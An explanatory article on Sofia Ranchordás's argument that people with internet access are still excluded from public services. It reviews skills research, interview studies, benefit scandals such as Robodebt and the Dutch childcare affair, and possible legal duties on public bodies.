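# Sofia Ranchordás on digital exclusion beyond internet access

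## How Ranchordás explains the exclusion of people who are online

Digital exclusion is the inability to use digital services well enough to take part in society or exercise one's rights. In the early years of the internet, the phrase mostly referred to people without a connection, and the remedy was more infrastructure. Communication researchers have since found that many people with a connection still cannot find, understand or complete what they need online. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás applies that finding to the state. She argues that people in rich countries who have a phone and a working connection are losing the practical use of their legal rights because they cannot cope with the online systems that public bodies now use to deal with them.

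Ranchordás is a professor of administrative law at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Administrative law covers how public bodies make decisions about people and how people can contest those decisions. She also holds a part-time chair at Luiss Guido Carli in Rome, according to Tilburg University's staff page *Sofia Ranchordás*. Her research project on vulnerability in the automated state runs from 2023 to 2028, with teams at Tilburg and Lund University in Sweden.

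Ranchordás first developed her argument in several columns for I-CONnect, the blog of the *International Journal of Constitutional Law*, which she wrote in 2020 while at the University of Groningen. The March column, *Automation of Public Services and Digital Exclusion* (2020), already contains the core of the argument. She published a longer paper, *The Digitization of Government and Digital Exclusion* (2020), the same year. The central text, *Connected but still excluded?* (2022), is a handbook chapter that circulated as a preprint in 2021. She has since written about how officials treat citizens' mistakes, in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (2022), and about vulnerability, often with Malou Beck, a doctoral researcher on the Tilburg team.

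### Digital government and digital by default

In the longer 2020 paper, Ranchordás follows the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, in distinguishing digital government from the older "e-government". E-government put forms and documents on the internet but left the offices that handled them largely unchanged. Under digital government, authorities reorganise the service itself by sharing data, merging several services into one portal, and automating decisions in part or in full.

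Ranchordás accepts that digital government has benefits. Bulk decisions cost less, software makes fewer data-entry errors than tired clerks, and by 2019 about 90% of internet users in Sweden, Estonia, Finland and Denmark chose an online portal when they needed something from the state. She objects to the policy that usually accompanies these changes, digital by default, which makes the online channel the normal way to deal with a public body. The British government once estimated that adopting this policy would save between £1.7 billion and £1.8 billion a year.

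Digital by default keeps the counter and the telephone line, but Ranchordás worries that they will then be neglected. Behavioural research suggests that people tend to accept the preset option, so most move to the portal, and a counter with few visitors is easy to underfund. The portal is also self-service. Citizens fill in the form alone at home, and the procedure has no role for the civil servant who used to help older or illiterate visitors complete it.

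Private companies have done much the same to their customers, but in the March column Ranchordás argues that the state's position is different because consumers in a working market can go elsewhere. Someone who hates one bank's app can try another bank, but someone who cannot use the benefits portal has no alternative, and she is legally entitled to what she is applying for. The contrast is slightly overstated, since a customer may find that every bank in town has closed its branches, and Ranchordás herself concedes in the 2022 chapter that the line between public and private is getting harder to draw. The legal difference still holds, because a public body that loses claimants who are hard to serve has failed to carry out the law, and may even save money by it, whereas a bank that loses such customers has only lost business.

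### Three digital divides

Ranchordás openly relies almost entirely on other disciplines to explain the causes of exclusion. The 2022 chapter reviews about two decades of research, mainly in communication science and sociology, and presents no new data. Researchers call this subject the digital divide and now distinguish three levels of it.

The first-level divide is unequal access to the internet. It has shrunk a great deal but has not disappeared. The European Commission reported in 2019 that 80 million Europeans never went online because they had no device, could not afford one or found using the internet too difficult. Access can also be unreliable. The longer 2020 paper mentions low-income American households that officially have a connection but keep losing it.

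The second-level divide is inequality in skills, an idea Ranchordás takes from the sociologist Eszter Hargittai. Two Dutch communication scholars, Alexander van Deursen and Jan van Dijk, divide internet skills into four kinds. In a benefit claim, roughly speaking, operational skills let a person use the browser and upload a payslip. Formal skills let her navigate menus and links without getting lost, informational skills let her find the right rule and judge whether it covers her case, and strategic skills let her use all of these to get the money. Many people who are quick on social media have only the operational and formal skills, which is why Ranchordás rejects the idea that young people are "digital natives" who will be fine.

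The third-level divide concerns what people get out of being online, given their position in society. Ranchordás describes it more loosely as the way technology worsens older inequalities, and explains it through digital capital, meaning the habits, aptitudes and resources that let a person benefit from technology. The concept builds on the work of the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who treated money, education and connections as forms of capital that people can exchange for one another. Daniel Calderón Gómez, whose study of young people in Madrid Ranchordás cites, found that people can convert these older forms into digital capital, and digital capital back into them. For example, two applicants may have the same phone and the same score on a skills test, but only the first has a laptop, a quiet evening or a sister who does the accounts for a small firm. The first applicant therefore has more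 digital capital, a difference that the skills divide doesn't cover.

In a later column, *Administrative Vulnerability and Digital Technology*, Ranchordás (2020) prefers to speak of a spectrum, or several, on which everybody has a place. "Levels" suggests that everyone progresses in order, which does not quite fit, since a person can lose her connection after years of competent use, or have excellent skills and no time. A spectrum also better accounts for people who read poorly but own a smartphone, a group that particularly worries Ranchordás. Programmes to extend connectivity miss them because they are already connected. They may be ashamed to admit that they cannot manage, so they make mistakes without anyone knowing they needed help.

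### Reading, digital skills, data and algorithms

Ranchordás discusses literacy at greater length than most writers on the subject, starting with the basic ability to read and write. Digital government is overwhelmingly written. Even in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, some adults struggle to understand what they read or to express themselves in writing, and migrants may face the same forms in a language they are still learning. Talking to a clerk was easier for these people than any web form is likely to be, but the move to online portals took that option away.

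People also need digital literacy, the ability to find, understand, judge and use information and services through digital technology. Ordinary phone use does not teach the critical skills this involves. Data literacy means knowing how platforms make money, who collects one's data, and how to change a privacy setting. Ranchordás cites the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy exploited the data of millions of Facebook users, as evidence that far more people lack data literacy than lack the other kinds. Algorithmic literacy, the newest kind, means being aware that software may be sorting one's request and having some idea of how.

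The list gets more demanding as it goes on, and less persuasive as an account of exclusion. Someone who cannot read a letter from the tax office is clearly excluded. But hardly anyone understands how a risk model weighs an application, including many of the officials who work with it, and most people who don't understand it still get their benefits. If ignorance of algorithms counts as exclusion, nearly everyone is excluded. Ranchordás makes a narrower and more believable claim in the longer 2020 paper, that welfare recipients who do not know what an authority can do with their data may hand over incriminating information without realising it.

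Ranchordás takes findings from communication research, such as that people with little schooling search the web less effectively, and asks how these inequalities affect someone's legal position. Someone who overlooks an e-mail notification can miss the deadline for lodging an objection, after which the decision may stand even if it was wrong. An accidental wrong figure in an income field can look like fraud to the authority that paid out money based on it. Skills researchers measure who makes such errors but say little about errors that cost people a right they would otherwise have had. Ranchordás wants administrative lawyers to fill this gap, chiefly by treating the result as a form of unequal treatment.

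### The average citizen

Ranchordás argues that public bodies build services that so many people cannot use because designers have an "average citizen" in mind. In the March column, this person can use a smartphone, reads and writes well, and can afford the equipment. The standard is higher by the 2022 chapter, where services presuppose "digital citizens" who use technology critically, effectively, securely and ethically. Ranchordás takes this description from political scientists and from Jannick Schou and Morten Hjelholt's research on Danish policy. If this description is right, the person designers imagine is much more capable with technology than the typical citizen, and the services exclude more people than the word "average" implies.

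In a footnote to a later chapter, *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, Ranchordás (2024) notes that "average consumer" is a legal term of art but "average citizen" is not. European courts use the average consumer, a reasonably well-informed and observant person, as the standard for deciding whether a trader has misled the public, and lawyers can argue about where that standard lies. Portal designers also assume an average citizen, but no statute defines that person and nobody has to defend the choice.

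Ranchordás's explanation is weakest in its evidence for what designers assume. She relies on secondary literature and the finished product, without design briefs or interviews with the people who wrote them. Inferring designers' assumptions from the product is reasonable, but the inference would fail wherever an authority knew that many users would struggle and went ahead to save money, which would be a worse fault than a lack of imagination. Ranchordás has at times suggested this herself. In the 2024 preprint *Empathy as a Public Value*, Beck and Ranchordás write that governments conceived many of these policies primarily to cut costs.

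### Rights denied twice

The 2022 chapter is best known for its claim that digital inequality denies vulnerable citizens their rights twice. This happens when an authority uses software to estimate who is likely to cheat, because a person's ethnicity, low income or neighbourhood can raise their score and make an investigation more likely. It happens again when the same person cannot complete the online procedure for claiming a benefit or contesting a decision.

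Ranchordás gives two slightly different explanations for exclusion at the portal. In the chapter's abstract, she attributes it to people's lack of access, information, time and skills, while in the body she attributes it to the design of technology and to what digital government expects of its users. Both explanations may describe the same facts, but the second blames the system rather than the citizen, and her later work follows it.

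The claim that these are two denials of one thing depends on how often the same people suffer both. A skilled software engineer with a foreign surname may get a bad score but use the portal easily, while a pensioner from the majority population may have a spotless score and no idea how to log in. The chapter supports the overlap with citations but gives no figures. A few years later, Ranchordás and Beck (2025), in *Vulnerability*, describe a mechanism that gives the claim more substance. A biased algorithm flags a welfare recipient with a low income, poor literacy and weak digital skills for investigation. Because she finds the forms hard, she makes mistakes in them, which then seem to confirm that the algorithm was right. Here the two denials reinforce each other, so anyone who suffers both is worse off than the sum of the two would suggest. How often this happens has to be judged from the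 evidence on failed benefit systems.

### From disadvantaged groups to anyone in a bad moment

In the early columns, the excluded are recognisable groups: older people, migrants, and people with little education or money. During 2020, Ranchordás began to include a wider range of people. Her September column, *Bureaucracy and Vulnerability in the (Digital) Administrative State* (2020), places some of the blame on bureaucracy rather than technology. She argues that digital government inherits the paper bureaucracy, so a single parent entitled to several benefits may face dozens of complicated forms whether they arrive by post or on a screen. She also wrote that the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, could not be blamed on technology as such.

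If bureaucracy is part of the problem, people with good digital skills can still be excluded. Two months later, Ranchordás called the wider problem administrative vulnerability, which she defined as "the full or partial inability to exercise rights before public authorities" and to participate in public life on equal terms. A death in the family, a divorce or the loss of a job can make anyone vulnerable in this way, whatever their education or income. These events also send people to the authorities, so people need the state most when they are least able to deal with it. This is probably the strongest point in her account, since readers can see that it is true without a theory of disadvantage.

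The longer 2020 paper repeats a list of obstacles from van Dijk and his colleague Kenneth Hacker that begins with "mental access", by which they meant lack of interest and anxiety about computers. In the November column, the corresponding item is lack of time or mental capacity, with stress as the example. This changes the obstacle from an attitude towards computers to a condition that can affect anyone.

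Ranchordás gives three reasons why the problem is so widespread. Budget cuts have left fewer officials to help people. Automation makes exceptional cases harder to notice. And designers of public websites consider permanent disabilities, at least in principle, but make no provision for usually competent people who are temporarily unable to cope.

In the November column, Ranchordás divides the causes into exogenous ones, which come from outside the person, such as socioeconomic conditions, and endogenous ones, which come from within, such as psychological conditions, lack of time and illiteracy. This division is debatable, since a cleaner with two jobs is short of time because of her wages, and illiteracy usually has a lot to do with schools. Ranchordás seems to have later accepted something like this objection. In her 2024 chapter on the invisible citizen, she calls vulnerability primarily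 a social construct, which arises because law and bureaucracy fail to allow for the way such factors accumulate. On this view, a long form, a short deadline and nobody to answer the telephone would prevent a divorced person from claiming a benefit, which the divorce by itself would not do.

The theory behind the change comes from Martha Fineman, an American legal scholar. Fineman rejects the usual legal practice of listing vulnerable groups, such as children or migrants, and treating everyone else as self-sufficient. She argues that vulnerability is universal, because everyone has a body that can fail and everyone depends on others at some point. A state that builds its institutions around the independent adult therefore misunderstands the people it governs. Fineman calls for a "responsive" state that helps people build resilience. Ranchordás and Beck accept this and add that in digital government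 the state often creates the vulnerability, though unintentionally, which strengthens the case for making the state deal with it.

Beck and Ranchordás take the idea of layers from the bioethicist Florencia Luna. Luna objects to treating "vulnerable" as a fixed label and instead describes separate layers of vulnerability that can build up, interact and be removed. Being a single mother of four may be one layer. A low income and poor health add others, and one layer can trigger the next in what Luna calls a cascade. The layers explain why group membership is a poor guide to vulnerability. Beck and Ranchordás imagine an upper-middle-class man whom nobody would think vulnerable, but who is lonely, in poor mental health and just out of a gruelling divorce. They compare him with a citizen who has a documented learning disability, but whose supportive partner and comfortable income make up for most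 of it. The man may well fare worse at the portal. Wealth is not a reliable guide either. *Vulnerability in (Dutch) Administrative Law* (2024), the introduction to a special issue of the *Tilburg Law Review*, puts a poor benefit claimant alongside a rich and highly educated parent who is trying to secure suitable schooling for a child with behavioural problems.

### Whom to help first

Everyone is vulnerable in some way, but knowing this does not help an office with a limited budget decide who gets a home visit and who gets a link to the website. Beck (2024), writing from within the project, makes this objection most fully in *Empowering Vulnerability*. Beck calls the universal approach hard to put into practice, partly because it disregards the limits of state resources, and warns that it may leave the people at greatest risk with too little protection. Beck's test case is disabled people.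 About 29% of disabled people in the European Union were at risk of poverty in 2020, so many depend on services that have moved online.

Going back to group labels has its own drawbacks, though. Beck cites research by Florian Pethig and colleagues which found that labelling disabled people as vulnerable can put them off the digital services meant for them. A group label also obscures the fact that a deaf applicant and one with a cognitive impairment need quite different things from a website.

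The layered account is meant to resolve the dilemma. Ranchordás and Beck reply that everyone can become vulnerable, but people are not equally exposed, and an authority can look at how many layers a person carries and how they interact. This answers the charge that the concept makes no distinctions, but it is less convincing as guidance for an official with many people waiting. Loneliness and a recent divorce do not show up in a benefits file, and an authority that set out to record them would be collecting the sort of intimate data that Ranchordás does not trust it to hold. The layers are also not ranked by urgency. Luna published a procedure for ranking them in 2019, but Ranchordás and Beck use that article for the idea of cascades and do not take up the ranking.

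Beck proposes a more practical solution, which is to treat vulnerability the way the social model of disability treats disability. British disabled activists worked out that model in the 1970s, and it locates disability in the barriers that society puts in front of people with impairments. With this approach, an authority can take targeted measures without declaring anyone weak. Officials then have to rank barriers instead of people, which is much easier. For example, they could find the page where a third of applicants give up, and put a telephone number on it, without knowing who is lonely or newly divorced.

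## What surveys, interviews and failed benefit systems show

Ranchordás's 2022 chapter contains no original data, so her factual claims depend on other people's research. Skills tests, surveys and interviews provide good evidence that many people who are online cannot use public services without help. Showing that they lose money or rights as a result is harder, and the most useful evidence comes from benefit systems that failed badly.

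### Skills tests

The most direct evidence comes from van Deursen and van Dijk (2008), the two Dutch scholars whose four kinds of internet skill Ranchordás borrows. Most earlier researchers had asked people to rate their own abilities, which is unreliable. In *Using Online Public Services*, van Deursen and van Dijk instead gave people nine assignments to complete on a computer, all things the government assumed any citizen could do. When an assignment named a website, the researchers picked one with a good usability score. They recruited 109 people in the Twente region of the Netherlands by dialling random telephone numbers, then filled quotas for sex, age and education. Participants all used the internet at least once a month for more than e-mail, a condition that excluded about a fifth of the Dutch population.

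On average, participants completed 80% of the operational tasks, such as saving a file or filling in a web form, and 72% of the formal ones, such as finding contact details on sites with different layouts. They completed 62% of the informational tasks but only 25% of the strategic ones. One of the two strategic tasks was to find out what they could claim from an employer who had underpaid them, which is close to what a benefit claimant has to do. Education predicted success on all four kinds of task. Age mattered only for operational and formal tasks, and people under 30 did no better than older participants on the other two kinds. Years of internet experience didn't help with informational or strategic tasks either, so practice alone will probably not solve the problem.

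The 25% figure is less reliable than it looks because it averages two tasks, one of which, ranking political parties by their positions on three issues, has little to do with exercising a right. The sample was small, and the tests date from 2007, before most people had a smartphone. More seriously, nobody tried the same tasks on paper. Van Deursen and van Dijk wondered whether strategic skill largely reflects general intellectual ability, and whether familiarity with bureaucracy plays a part, though they doubted that it affected such simple assignments. If either matters much, some of the people who failed online would also have failed with a printed leaflet. The tests show that the government was wrong about what citizens could do online, but not that the internet caused their difficulties.

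The laboratory tasks also measured what people could do unaided. Participants who had someone at home to help them did worse on these tasks than those who did not, presumably because people who struggle are more likely to seek help. Outside the laboratory, some of them would have submitted a benefit claim with a relative's help.

### What the official figures measure

Official statistics cover far more people but measure skill more crudely. According to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), 93% of people in the EU used the internet every week in 2025, but 40% lacked basic digital skills. Even if everyone in the other 7% lacks those skills, about a third of the population goes online every week without them. Only about 4% did not use the internet at all in 2025, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website.

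Ranchordás is therefore right that lack of skill is now much more common than lack of a connection. But people still offline are concentrated in groups likely to need help from the state. *Online but still falling behind*, an article on barriers that remain after people get access, cites 2020 EU data showing that 24% of people with little or no education and 26% of economically inactive people did not use the internet.

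Cedefop's *Adults (16-74 year-olds) with at least basic digital skills (%)* explains that the indicator is a proxy. Statisticians ask people about selected activities in five areas, such as safety and creating digital content, and infer skills from the answers. People count as having basic skills only if they have done at least one activity in every area. The indicator therefore doesn't show that 40% of Europeans cannot use a benefits portal. A retired woman who files her tax return online every year may count as unskilled because she has never created any digital content, and a student who qualifies in all five areas may have no idea how to contest a decision.

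Figures on use also suggest that the indicator is a poor guide to who can use public services online. Morte-Nadal and Esteban-Navarro (2025), in *Recommendations for digital inclusion in the use of European digital public services*, report that 75% of internet users in the EU dealt with public authorities online over a year. Fewer than 56% of people in the same European dataset had basic digital skills, so many people without them must have dealt with an authority online, though not necessarily for anything as hard as a benefit claim.

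Low skills also exclude people only to the extent that the state has moved online. In Romania, 31.8% of people have basic digital skills, according to bne IntelliNews' *Bulgaria, Romania lag EU peers on digital skills, Eurostat data shows*, but fewer than a quarter of internet users there deal with authorities online. The Netherlands has the EU's highest share of people with basic skills, at 84%, but the state there expects much more of them. *Directing Digital Citizenship* (Rebergen, Swart and Broersma, 2025) cites estimates that 2.5 million of the country's 17 million people lack basic digital skills, while about 4.5 million adults have trouble dealing with government services. Definitions vary between such estimates, but one would expect a gap like this if people struggle with official language, paperwork and stress as well as with computers.

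The EU wants 80% of people to have basic digital skills by 2030. According to a European Commission report summarised by Misheva (2026) in *State of the Digital Decade 2026*, the share is expected to be 68% by then and to reach 80% only in 2037, partly because training does not reach the people who most need it.

### Watching people try

Denmark has the highest rate of online contact with authorities in the EU, at 98.6% of internet users, partly because of a legal obligation. Since November 2014, everyone over 15 has had to use a digital mailbox called Digital Post for official letters unless they opt out. The share of the population with a mailbox rose from about 70% at the start of that year to almost 90% when the government enrolled people automatically. For Schou and Pors's study *Digital by default?*, a researcher spent about 80 hours in 2013 and 2014 shadowing staff at a Danish citizen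 service centre, where people get help with online services, and further fieldwork followed in 2017. The people with the worst difficulties were often "signed up" in the official statistics although they could not use the system, which means they can miss decisions about their benefits.

Interviews with people in this position show more clearly what goes wrong. For *The Regime of Self-Optimization* (Smit, Swart and Broersma, 2025), researchers spent a year and a half visiting libraries, a community centre and a vocational school in two of the poorer regions of the Netherlands. They observed 41 adults with low literacy and interviewed 23 of them. Bianca, 57, wanted to register for a digital skills course. The municipality told her to download a form, fill it in and upload it, but the file would not open on her phone. The helpdesk suggested using a computer or a Gmail account. She had neither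 and was ashamed to admit it, so she thanked the employee and hung up. The municipality presumably had no record that anything had gone wrong.

Another participant, Asaf, had access to the services but lacked skill and confidence, and was so afraid of making a mistake that he withdrew. Barbara, who is partly disabled, managed well while a social worker came to her home every week. On his advice she accepted a free laptop and a course so that she could arrange things herself, but she lost the practical help and the company. Her case supports Ranchordás's suspicion that digital services displace human help even where nobody formally abolishes it.

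Smit and colleagues interpret all this as a "regime" in which neoliberal policy makes citizens responsible for constantly improving themselves. The individual stories are more persuasive than the theory, since a badly designed form would have stopped Bianca whatever political philosophy lay behind it. The researchers also found that people learned more easily with others they trusted, although not everyone has such people around.

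Dutch public libraries had 15 information points for digital government in 2019 and 741 by 2025. In the autumn of 2020, Rebergen and colleagues studied the people who provide help, observing three libraries for 99 hours and interviewing 24 staff and volunteers. Some visitors could use a computer well but got stuck on the official language. Privacy rules kept librarians from helping with letters that contained personal information, even when they knew the answer. One woman had completed a damage report on screen and wanted to print and scan it, not realising that she could submit it directly. While she and a staff member were working out how to print it, the site logged her out for security reasons and she lost everything she had entered.

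The woman in the library made a reasonable assumption, whatever her level of skill. In *Automated Government for Vulnerable Citizens* (2021), Ranchordás and Luisa Scarcella, then a researcher in digital taxation at the University of Antwerp, point out that some authorities do make people fill in a form online and then print, sign and post it. They argue that technology has often added a layer to the old bureaucracy instead of replacing it, and she had to deal with both.

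None of these studies can establish how common such experiences are. Smit and colleagues looked for people with low literacy in places that offer help, and Schou and Pors studied an office that people visit when they are stuck. Rebergen and colleagues did their research during the pandemic, when few vulnerable people came in, so they relied heavily on librarians' accounts. People who have given up are unlikely to appear in any of the three studies. Together, though, the studies make it hard to believe that an internet connection and a basic course would be enough.

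### Knowing what to do and doing it

Asaf's fear of mistakes differs somewhat from a lack of skill. The Dutch Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the government, examined this kind of problem in a 2017 report, published in English as *Why Knowing What to Do Is Not Enough*. The council distinguishes the capacity to think from the capacity to act. Someone may understand exactly what a letter requires her to do and still not open the next one, make a plan, get started, or keep going after a setback. Drawing on psychological research, the council argues that the capacity to act depends partly on temperament and that a good education does not guarantee it. Stress and mental overload reduce it.

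Ranchordás and Scarcella cite the report to support their claim that designers of digital government wrongly assume people have enough time and mental capacity. The report does support that claim, and it makes it more plausible that administrative vulnerability can affect almost anyone for a time. But the council's reasoning applies just as well to paper, so the report is much stronger evidence that stress matters than that moving services online causes the problem. An online form that saves a draft and sends a reminder may be easier for a stressed person to complete than a twelve-page paper form, while one that logs her out halfway through is harder.

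### How Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch tax authority created debts

Ranchordás often uses benefit scandals to show the harm exclusion causes. In her 2024 chapter on the invisible citizen, she cites Robodebt in Australia and the Dutch childcare benefits affair as cases in which citizens' mistakes had serious consequences because authorities treated people who had never intended fraud as fraudsters. This description fits many of the Dutch families, but a great many people in Australia had made no mistake.

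Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office usually held totals for much longer periods. When the two did not match and the claimant did not produce payslips, the software spread the total evenly over the period. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The software would assign A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing. It would then record an overpayment for each of those thirteen and raise a debt.

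The Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021 and put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The royal commission on the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

The averaging was wrong regardless of a claimant's digital skill, but skill affected who could escape the debt, because the scheme left it to claimants to disprove it. Officials had previously asked employers for records, but now former claimants had to find payslips that might be several years old and enter the figures online. Someone with poor literacy would probably end up paying a false debt that a confident internet user who had kept their payslips could stop. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the first letters also omitted the dedicated helpline's telephone number.

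Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 and for almost two years let it make findings of fraud without human review. MiDAS could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a period and flag differences from the reported figures as suspicious. It sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding a job. If the person didn't reply within ten days, the system could automatically make a finding of fraud, which carried a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefit. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automatic findings and concluded that about 93% were wrong.

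Here an online channel clearly did deprive people of the chance to defend themselves. But a software engineer who had gone back to work and forgotten about the account was hardly safer than anyone else. Ranchordás and Scarcella group MiDAS with TurboTax, a popular American tax-return program, as privately developed software that comes between citizens and the state. The comparison obscures an important difference, since taxpayers use TurboTax to prepare their returns, whereas the agency used MiDAS to accuse people.

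The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, according to Ranchordás and Scarcella, and the number of recognised victims has since grown well beyond that. They write that most became victims because they could not navigate the system. Some had misunderstood the legal requirements or lacked digital skills, and others could not prove their innocence once accused. Ranchordás and Scarcella do not divide the cases among these causes, so the share due to digital exclusion is unknown.

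Much of the damage came from the authority's position that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs had no right to any of the benefit. Parents who could not account for a few hundred euros could therefore be told to repay a whole year's benefit, often well over €10,000. The parliamentary committee that investigated the affair titled its 2020 report *Ongekend onrecht*, or "unprecedented injustice". Better digital skills might have prevented some of the original errors, but they would not have reduced the penalty.

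Other families had not made mistakes that a more capable parent would have avoided. The Dutch National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the authority had stopped payments to 232 families because it suspected their childminding agency. The authority also scored applicants for risk, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that one indicator was whether they had Dutch nationality. A foreign parent with excellent Dutch and a flawless application could still get a higher risk score.

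These cases partly support Ranchordás's claim that the same people are denied their rights twice, by risk scores and by procedures they cannot complete. The Dutch affair involved both, and Ranchordás and Scarcella report that more than half of the families had an immigrant or otherwise vulnerable background. Robodebt and MiDAS fit less well, because their central fault was to treat uneven earnings as suspicious, regardless of who earned them. The double denial therefore occurred in at least one major case, but it does not usually explain how automated benefit systems fail. In all three countries, people with poor skills were least able to correct errors that officials and their software had created or magnified.

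### How Swedish regions write about citizens

Ranchordás has recently begun to collect evidence herself. With Ellinor Blom Lussi of Lund University, she studied how Swedish regional governments portray citizens in their strategies for artificial intelligence. Leiden University's *Professor Sofia Ranchordás examines citizenship and datafication in AI governance* (2026) summarises a lecture on the findings. Citizens were marginal in these strategies, which Ranchordás considers strikingly at odds with a welfare model built on solidarity. She argues that efficiency and individual responsibility have become central instead, and attributes the change partly to market-style management reforms and political talk of welfare fraud.

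The Swedish regions' strategies partly fill a gap in Ranchordás's account of the "average citizen", which had relied on secondary literature for what public bodies assume. The authorities wrote the strategies themselves, but these documents are limited evidence of how services work in practice. Swedish regions mainly run health care, while municipalities and a national agency handle most cash benefits, so the strategies show little about the forms on which claimants get stuck. An authority could also write a strategy about efficiency and still run a very good telephone line.

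### Services that work without an application

Digital services have made things easier for many people. Ranchordás and Scarcella accept that a growing number of citizens benefit from them, and Rebergen and colleagues, though otherwise critical, write that digitalisation has made Dutch public services more efficient for most users. Older people use digital services too. Eurostat found that 37% of internet users aged 65 to 74 looked up information on public authorities' websites in 2025, compared with 41% of those aged 16 to 24.

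The strongest counterexample to Ranchordás is a service that requires no action from the citizen. In *Can Computers Automate Welfare?*, Larsson and Haldar (2021) examined child benefit in Norway. When a child is born, the welfare agency's system finds the parents in the national register and, in many cases, starts paying them without an application. Those parents get the money even if they cannot read a form or bear to open a letter. Even a well-designed portal is unlikely to help such parents as much.

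Many Norwegian parents still do not get the benefit automatically, even though the rules are simple and the register holds enough data for most cases. Larsson and Haldar explain this by arguing that an authority can achieve only two of three aims at once: paying exactly the right people, including everyone, and leaving lawmakers free to write rules without regard to what the computer needs. For example, to make payments both accurate and complete, lawmakers may need to define a family the way the register does, even if some children live in arrangements it does not capture.

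The Norwegian and Australian agencies both acted on data they already held, without waiting for citizens to act. When data are missing in Norway, a parent has to apply, as everyone once did, whereas the Australian agency responded to missing data by charging people with a debt. Automation can therefore reduce the exclusion Ranchordás describes, provided that the authority does not charge people because its data are incomplete.

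AI assistants might also help, since they can explain an official letter in plain words or in another language. Eurostat found that 35% of internet users in the EU used generative AI in 2025. The share was 65% among those aged 16 to 24 and 14% among those aged 55 to 74. These figures do not show whether an assistant can help someone with weak skills complete a benefit claim. Someone like Bianca might find it easier to admit her problem to a chatbot than to a helpdesk, but she would still need a device that could open the form.

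## The legal argument for duties on public bodies

The fact that many people struggle with a portal does not by itself put a public body under a legal duty. Ranchordás also has to show that the law gives these people something which the portal takes away. She never sets the argument out step by step, but the 2022 chapter and the longer 2020 paper together contain one that runs roughly like this:

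1. The law entitles people to certain public services, such as a benefit for anyone who meets its conditions.
2. Only one public body provides each service, so nobody can take their claim elsewhere.
3. Anyone who cannot use that body's channel therefore loses some or all of the entitlement in practice.
4. Some people cannot use an online channel without help, even if they have a connection.
5. A public body may not let its choice of channel cost people an entitlement unless it has a good enough reason.
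6. It must therefore offer these people a way in that they can use, unless that would be disproportionate.

Skills tests and interviews support the fourth step. A government lawyer would probably attack the third, arguing that entitlements always come with procedures and that a benefit parliament grants on application belongs only to those who apply. Ranchordás could reply that parliament required an application but not the use of a portal, so an authority that insists on the portal has added its own condition. This reply works when the online requirement is an agency's policy, but fails when a statute imposes it, as with Denmark's digital mailbox. She then needs a higher norm, such as a constitutional right.

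The fifth step needs a legal basis, and Ranchordás looks for one in several sources. An invented case shows how far each source applies. Suppose a woman whose only device is a smartphone has just lost her husband. The benefits authority learns of the death and recalculates her housing benefit, but wrongly counts his pension for three months after he died. It places a decision in her portal account telling her to repay €1,400. An automatic e-mail notifies her only that she has a new message, and she overlooks it because it arrives nine days after the funeral. She has six weeks to object but does not see the decision until the ninth week. By then it is final, although an objection would almost certainly have succeeded.

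### The right to internet access

Lawyers who write about digital rights have often debated whether internet access should be a human right. European judges came to the subject through freedom of expression. In *Yıldırım v. Turkey*, for example, the European Court of Human Rights treated the blocking of websites as a limit on that freedom. Ranchordás considers this approach too narrow. The widow has a working phone and nobody has blocked her access, so even a right to free broadband would give her little that she doesn't already have.

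Ranchordás would widen digital rights to cover the ability to use technology and take part in society through it. This describes the problem better, but it doesn't specify what the authority owes the widow. She may also not want to get better at using technology. She wants to tell someone that the sum is wrong, and a conversation at a counter would be enough.

### Equal treatment

In the 2022 chapter, Ranchordás calls unequal treatment the primary legal dimension of digital exclusion. An authority that accepts applications only online, or makes it very difficult to apply offline, may unintentionally treat people with weak digital skills unfairly. The closest legal category is indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification.

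Low digital skill is not itself a protected ground in discrimination law, which typically covers characteristics such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. A claimant therefore has to use one of these as a proxy for skill, for example by showing that the portal disadvantages older people. Age is a poor proxy, since van Deursen and van Dijk found that education predicts skill more consistently, but few discrimination laws protect people with little schooling. Some lists of grounds are open-ended, such as the one in the European Convention on Human Rights, which also forbids discrimination based on "other status". A court could in principle interpret that phrase to include poor literacy.

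Discrimination law compares groups. A 78-year-old widow who missed an e-mail may therefore have an argument based on age, but a 45-year-old widow with a degree who missed it for the same reason has no discrimination argument. This is a problem for Ranchordás, who holds that almost anyone can become administratively vulnerable, because evidence for that claim makes it harder to show that a particular group is excluded.

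Beck and Ranchordás partly answer this by appealing to substantive equality, which they take from Martha Fineman. On this view, treating people in unequal positions identically can preserve the inequality, and the state must sometimes treat people differently to give them the same opportunity. The authority could not then defend its portal by saying that everyone gets the same one. This is a reasonable account of what equality ought to mean, but the widow would usually still have to fit her case into the existing grounds and tests.

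Ranchordás's 2022 chapter puts equal treatment first, but she conceded in it that she knew of no judicial case that gave legal meaning to digital inequality. She wrote that legal scholars had not taken this perspective either, apart from those who study discrimination by algorithms.

### Due process

Due process requires, among other things, that people learn of a decision against them and get a fair chance to answer it. Ranchordás describes two ways an online procedure can take that chance away.

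In the longer 2020 paper, Ranchordás points out that what people do online while an authority handles their case can affect what happens to them in court. For example, if a claimant enters a wrong figure in a form and the authority takes it for fraud, her own entry may be the main evidence against her. A fair trial requires "equality of arms", meaning that neither side should suffer a serious procedural disadvantage. That is hard to maintain when the claimant did not understand the authority's form.

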